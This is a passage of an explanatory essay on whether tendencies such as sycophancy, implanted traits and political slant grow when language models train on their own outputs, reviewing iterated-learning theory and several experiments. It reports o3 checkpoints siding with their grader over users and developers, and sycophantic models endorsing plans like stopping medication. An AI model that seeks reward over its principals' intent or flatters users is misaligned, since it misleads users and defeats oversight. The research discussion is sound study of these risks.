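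The general strategy can therefore start out much rarer and still win. *Physics of RL*, an essay that explores the same idea with a toy model, finds that more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. On a log-log plot of these quantities, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. If the prediction about variety is right, the difference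 could come from the range of tasks each model trained on, but neither experiment varied that range while holding the rest of training fixed.

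## Restarting each round or continuing from the last model

The third premise of the runaway argument is that each round builds on the last. Developers can keep training the latest model, so that its weights carry over, or restart each round from the starting model and carry over only the generated text. Restarting often stops a tendency from growing, but not always.

### Chains of learners with the same prior

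The theory of loops that restart comes from research on how languages change. In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens in such chains in the long run if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Every learner starts with the same prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any examples. It then uses the examples to update these probabilities, and the result is its posterior.

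Suppose the learners consider two hypotheses about how an assistant treats mistaken users: it agrees with them in 80% of its replies ("mostly agree") or in 20% ("mostly correct"). The prior probabilities are 60% for "mostly agree" and 40% for "mostly correct". Each learner sees one reply from its predecessor.

If that reply agrees with the user, the posterior probability of "mostly agree" is

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%.

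If the reply corrects the user, the same calculation gives 27%. The learner picks one of the two hypotheses at random, weighted by their posterior probabilities, then writes a reply that follows it.

A new learner switches to "mostly correct" 26% of the time if its predecessor held "mostly agree", and to "mostly agree" 39% of the time if its predecessor held "mostly correct". Over many rounds, the share of chains that hold "mostly agree" approaches 39/(39 + 26) = 60%, which is its prior probability. The table shows this percentage for two opposite starting points.

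| First learner | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of "mostly correct" | 0 | 39 | 53 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| Certain of "mostly agree" | 100 | 74 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 60 |

Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses, as long as a chain can eventually get from each hypothesis to every other. This is because, if a hypothesis comes from the prior and the examples come from that hypothesis, a new hypothesis drawn from the posterior also follows the prior distribution.

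The first learner's beliefs therefore stop affecting the outcome, and a 60% lean towards one hypothesis stays at 60%. This figure is an average over many chains, and any single chain keeps switching between the two hypotheses.

Showing each learner more examples slows this process but doesn't change where it ends. A chain that starts with probability 1 on "mostly correct" takes 4 rounds to come within a percentage point of the prior when each learner sees one reply, and 78 rounds when each sees ten.

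People show a similar pattern. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites an experiment in which chains of participants learned mathematical functions from one another's answers. Within four generations, the chains settled on rising straight lines, whatever functions the first participants had seen.

In a self-training loop that restarts each round, the starting model serves as the prior. A loop that continues from the latest model resembles a single learner that treats its own replies as new evidence. In the example, this learner's belief in "mostly agree" would go from 60% to either 86% or 27% after one reply. Its average belief over many runs would stay at 60%, but in each run the learner would become almost certain of one hypothesis, which would be "mostly correct" in 40% of runs.

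### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The result changes if learners always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome then depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners.

The table gives the long-run share of rounds, in per cent, in which a chain holds "mostly agree".

| Replies seen per round | Drawing from the posterior, 51% prior | Drawing from the posterior, 60% prior | Picking the most probable, either prior |
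|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 51 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 51 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 51 | 60 | 87 |
| 10 | 51 | 60 | 84 |

The more common kind of reply decides the outcome, and the prior matters only in a tie, which requires an even number of replies. A prior of 51% breaks ties just as reliably as a prior of 60%, so a barely measurable lean can produce a 90% majority.

Linguists have used this to explain why nearly all languages share certain features. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, weak learning biases may be enough to produce patterns with almost no exceptions, so a universal pattern is not evidence of a strong bias.

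Neural networks can show the same effect. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi and colleagues with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned monotone quantifiers, such as "at least three", which stay true when more things are added, slightly more easily than others. The chains started from random points and came to produce mostly monotone quantifiers.

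The number of examples also matters in these simulations. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews models in which regular structure emerged faster when learners saw less of the language, up to a limit. A regular language can survive on a small sample, whereas a language of arbitrary pairings survives only if every learner sees every pairing.

### Applying the theory to language models

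Ren, Guo and colleagues applied iterated learning to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). In their version, each learner studies its predecessor's examples, rules out hypotheses that fail a task, and picks the most probable of those that remain. They conclude that after enough rounds the learners become certain of one hypothesis, which sits at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses the task allows.

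As worded, this guarantee is too strong for small samples. In the two-reply example, a chain that holds "mostly agree" still switches to "mostly correct" in 4% of rounds, however long it runs. With very large samples, each learner identifies its predecessor's hypothesis almost perfectly, so the chain rarely leaves its starting hypothesis. Amplification requires learners that pick the most probable hypothesis and see little enough data for the prior to affect their choice.

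Ren and colleagues' first experiments changed only the text in the prompt. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku had to work out which of five objects switched on a light, then write new examples for the next round. Because the weights stayed fixed, every round began with the same prior. The models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero within a few rounds.

To create a known bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and told the models to turn off the screen after the experiment. The models increasingly concluded that the screen did not switch on the light. When the examples gave only weak evidence, this conclusion became nearly certain under five of six versions of the prompt.

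Checking the rules against the original examples reduced errors. The older GPT-3.5 model's final rule explained an average of 4.8 of the 8 original examples without a check and 7.7 with an external check. The check did not remove the bias about the screen, because rules with that bias could also explain the examples.

In another test, models invented acronyms and the words they stood for. The initial set contained four acronyms that were common English words, and the share of such acronyms grew over the rounds to about 94%. When the researchers passed on just the acronyms that were not common words, the share reached only 25%.

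Their last experiment did train the weights, using several rounds of DPO on Llama-2-7B and always continuing from the latest model. In each round the model wrote several responses to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Responses became much longer than those of the initial model or of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. When the researchers prompted the ranking model to favour concise answers, length grew more slowly and the responses stayed helpful. A much stronger preference for brevity made the responses less helpful.

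Ren and colleagues present this as amplification of the model's own preference for long answers. But a judge that gives longer answers higher marks would produce the same growth even in a model with no such preference. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and the effect of the instruction to the judge shows that the judge's criteria matter a great deal.

### Ten generations from the same base model

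*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tests the theory by restarting training from the original base model in each of ten generations. Each time, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on 50,000 passages written by the latest model. They used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and repeated each condition five times.

Several tendencies grew despite the restarts. With Llama-2, the share of regular verb forms in a fixed set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. In German it rose from 48% to 70%, and a related measure for Turkish rose from 71% to 91%. By the third generation, regular forms such as "wringed" had replaced rare irregular ones such as "wrung", while "went" mostly remained through all ten. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

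This is important evidence about tendencies that a model already has, because under the published procedure the base model writes the first generation's text. In that text, 64% of the English verb forms were regular. Learners that sampled from their posterior would have stayed near that level, so something that favours likely text must have caused the rise to 87%. The candidates in the loop are a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.95 and three passes over the data in every generation. Sumit and colleagues found that repeated passes and a top-p cut-off both concentrate probability.

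The paper's main test measures how consistently similar meanings get similar sentence structures. With no filter, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the researchers started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33.

The two chains ended at similar points, which fits the prediction that the starting text stops mattering. But the published procedure uses that text only to prompt the model, not to train it, so the chains were more alike at the start than their initial scores suggest.

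Keeping a random 70% of passages made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33, but keeping the 70% that a larger model judged most coherent and informative gave a score of 0.48. The same filter limited the rise in regular English verbs to 71%.

The paper interprets a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as a sign that the vocabulary narrowed, but this interpretation looks doubtful. The exponent measures how steeply word frequency drops from the most common word to the rarest, so a lower value means that common words dominate less. That can happen even while rare words disappear, as in Srivastava's experiment with GPT-2.

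### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues asked whether traits grow when models train on their predecessors' outputs. They first implanted a trait by training a model on a small set of examples, then let the loop run. The seven traits were:

- sycophancy
- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- misalignment, in the form of risky financial advice
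- pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored responses to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. The sycophancy questions described plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils. A run counted as amplification if the score in any round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points higher than it was just after the trait was implanted. This rule is generous because a single high round is enough, but it is also strict because a trait that starts above 85 can never qualify.

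In chat training, each round fine-tuned the original model on all of the latest model's replies to requests for advice, with no selection. Most traits stayed level or faded, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew when implanted with 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth round when implanted with 26.

Document training used the same loop with free-form text instead of chat replies. Across three traits and four models, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each round used 30 documents but stayed level or faded with 50.

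Larger training sets generally preserved traits without strengthening them. With enough examples, bliss survived for 20 rounds at about the same level.

A simple calculation explains this. Suppose the original model lacks the trait, and each round of training closes a fixed fraction of the gap in log-odds between that model and the training text. After 20 rounds, only about 1% of the implanted gap is left if the fraction is 80%, and about two-thirds is left if it is 98%. More data would bring the fraction closer to 100%. In this calculation the trait never rises above its implanted level, which fits the finding that growth was rare.

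The researchers also reran the chat cases that had shown amplification. In one group, they kept the same model with the implanted trait and changed only the later random choices. In the other, they implanted the trait again from scratch. The table shows how many reruns showed amplification.

| Trait | Same implanted model | Trait implanted again |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
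| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the latest model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Results varied even within a trait. Sycophancy grew again in 5 of 10 reruns of one setting, while the lucky trait grew again in 0 of 10 reruns of a comparable setting. Hopelessness grew again in most reruns that used the same implanted model.

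The figure of 1 in 170 makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the models in the second group never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify. This happened because the traits took hold abruptly. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the initial score from about 5 to about 40, and 18 examples raised it above 80.

### Continued preference training

Roe and colleagues got reliable growth only when they used DPO and continued from the latest model. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. Of the four traits they tested this way, lucky and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew. They did not test sycophancy.

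Restarting every round from the original model removed most of the effect, except when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset. In that case, the score stopped rising after the second round.

Continuing from the latest model was not enough by itself to cause amplification. The researchers saw none when they trained one model on its own documents round after round without preference pairs. In chat training, the results for hopelessness were much the same whether they restarted each round or continued from the latest model.

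The DPO formula shows why the combination is so effective. If training fitted the pairs perfectly, the new model would give each response y a probability proportional to

p_latest(y) · (p_latest(y) / p_original(y))^(1/β).

The second factor favours any behaviour that the latest model shows more often than the original model did, whether that behaviour is common or rare. The training therefore strengthens changes from the original model rather than the majority behaviour.

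Real training changes the model much less than the formula implies. Roe and colleagues mostly used 40 to 160 pairs per round and trained on them once. Suppose each round adds half of the current log-odds gap between the latest model and the original. The gap then grows by a factor of 1.5 every round if training continues from the latest model, but halves every round if training restarts from the original.

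The table shows this for an original model that agrees with mistaken users 60% of the time. The implanting step raises or lowers that rate slightly. All figures are agreement rates in per cent.

| Loop | After implanting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, implanted upwards | 65 | 67 | 71 | 82 | 94 |
| Restarted, implanted upwards | 65 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
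| Continued, implanted downwards | 55 | 52 | 49 | 35 | 13 |

In the last row, agreement starts as the majority behaviour but still collapses, because the implanting step lowered its rate. If that step had left the rate at exactly 60%, the chosen and rejected responses would agree equally often, and the loop would not change agreement on average.

The calculation also suggests why stronger training could produce some growth despite restarts. If a single round moved the model by more than the current gap between its predecessor and the original, even a restarted model would end up further from the original than its predecessor.

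Roe and colleagues found that the trait also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds earlier. The rejected responses therefore don't have to come from the original model, as long as they come from one that shows less of the trait than the latest model.

### The cost in coherence

In chat and document training, responses usually made less sense as traits grew. One model scored nearly the maximum for luckiness with responses that were mostly lucky emojis. Models whose hopelessness increased repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural defence, since people would notice if a model stopped making sense.

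Sycophancy was a partial exception. When it grew, the responses relied on stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent, and they endorsed plans such as stopping medication. The defence is therefore weaker for sycophancy than for the more eccentric traits.

Continued DPO also did less damage. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round.

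The researchers also estimated the branching factor, which is the average number of plausible next tokens the model had at each step. In the lucky runs where the trait grew, the branching factor rose too, so the output became more varied as the trait intensified. In three runs with especially strong training, the branching factor fell sharply after the second or third round and the text lost coherence.

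Sharpening does not easily explain this, because it should reduce the number of plausible continuations from the start. Training that pushes a model away from its original behaviour, however, can increase that number.

### Tendencies the model already has

A restart affects an implanted trait differently from one the model had from the beginning. Roe and colleagues restarted from a model without the implanted trait, or with much less of it, so every restart removed or reduced the trait. But if the original model already agrees with mistaken users 60% of the time, a restart returns it to 60%.

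Selection could then raise the agreement rate within each round. Suppose the developers select text by the power rule with an exponent of 2, and each round moves the model's agreement rate part of the way, in log-odds, towards the rate in the selected text. The table shows the agreement rate in per cent for a model that starts at 60%.

| Each round starts from | Share of the distance covered | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds |
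|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25% | 64 | 65 |
| Original model | 80% | 97 | >99.9 |
| Latest model | 25% | 73 | 98 |
| Latest model | 80% | 99 | >99.9 |

Restarting each round limits the growth only if training is weak. When each round covers less than half the distance, the rate eventually levels off, at about 65% if the share covered is a quarter, 77% if it is 40% and 90% if it is 45%. When each round covers half or more, the text carries enough of the gain forward for the tendency to become nearly certain. The rise in regular verb forms in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* fits this pattern, since that loop restarted every generation but trained on 50,000 passages three times.

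Restarts also failed to stop the word "AI" from spreading in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. The model used for each restart already tended to use the word, and the growing set of preference data passed the effects of earlier selection on to each new model.

Roe and colleagues' experiments therefore don't test the runaway argument directly. Their chat and document loops had no selection step, so the first premise did not apply. Their DPO loop selected for differences from the original model, which cancels out any tendency the two models share. None of the experiments started with a model's own slight lean, selected outputs by best-of-n or majority vote, and continued training from the latest model. They also used small datasets, single-turn prompts and models from only two families.

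The results are evidence against the broader idea that any tendency grows when a model trains on its own text. Such training alone seldom strengthened a trait, even in a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Political slant in GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a political leaning that GPT-2 already had, rather than one the researchers had implanted. The study used 1,518 American political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. GPT-2 read each article in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block. Before any fine-tuning, a classifier labelled 47.9% of GPT-2's articles as centrist, 46.8% as right-leaning and about 5% as left-leaning.

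The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the real articles, then repeatedly on its own continuations, starting each round from the latest weights. They generated text in three ways: always taking the most probable token, searching for a highly probable sequence, and sampling with a top-p of 0.9. All three favour likely text to some degree. With each method, the share of right-leaning articles had risen markedly after the second generation.

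Some of this shift came from how GPT-2 learned from human writing, although the experiment also has the elements of the runaway argument: a tendency of the model's own, selection for likely text and weights that carry over. At the start, centrist articles were slightly more common than right-leaning ones. Fine-tuning on the balanced set of real articles then raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%, before the model had trained on any of its own text.

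The measurements also become less reliable in later generations. By the tenth, the text was largely incoherent, and the classifier, which was trained on articles by professional journalists, may have labelled it as right-leaning for reasons unrelated to politics. However, Wang and colleagues checked one article in detail and found a clear shift while the text was still readable. By the fourth generation, a piece criticising Donald Trump's immigration policy had turned into praise of his character.

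They support their account with a simulation that doesn't use a language model. It starts with data spread symmetrically around 0.5 and fits a curve to them, giving more weight to values that are likely under a skewed "pre-trained" curve. Each later round fits a new curve to samples from the previous one, using the previous curve for the weights. The curves move towards 0.6 and become narrower. Without the weights, they stay where they are.

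If each weight equals the height of the curve at that point, every later round squares the previous curve, which is the power rule with an exponent of 2. The skewed curve then matters only in the first round, when it moves the peak to 0.6. Later rounds narrow the curve around that peak and bring its average closer to 0.6. This makes the simulation an example of sharpening, while the unweighted version copies the curve exactly.

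Wang and colleagues also tried three ways to stop the slant from growing, with the model always generating the most probable text. Training for five times as many passes over the data helped only in the early generations and made the text worse. Mixing in 10% real articles each round, or keeping all the earlier training data, stopped the slant from growing, even reduced it, and prevented the loss of quality.

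In the abstract of the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result, which is that the slant kept growing even when they reduced the loss of quality. Adding real text can therefore keep a model's output readable while its slant still grows. In the 2024 version, they also warn that the method may fail if the real text is itself one-sided, because that text then pulls the model towards its own slant.
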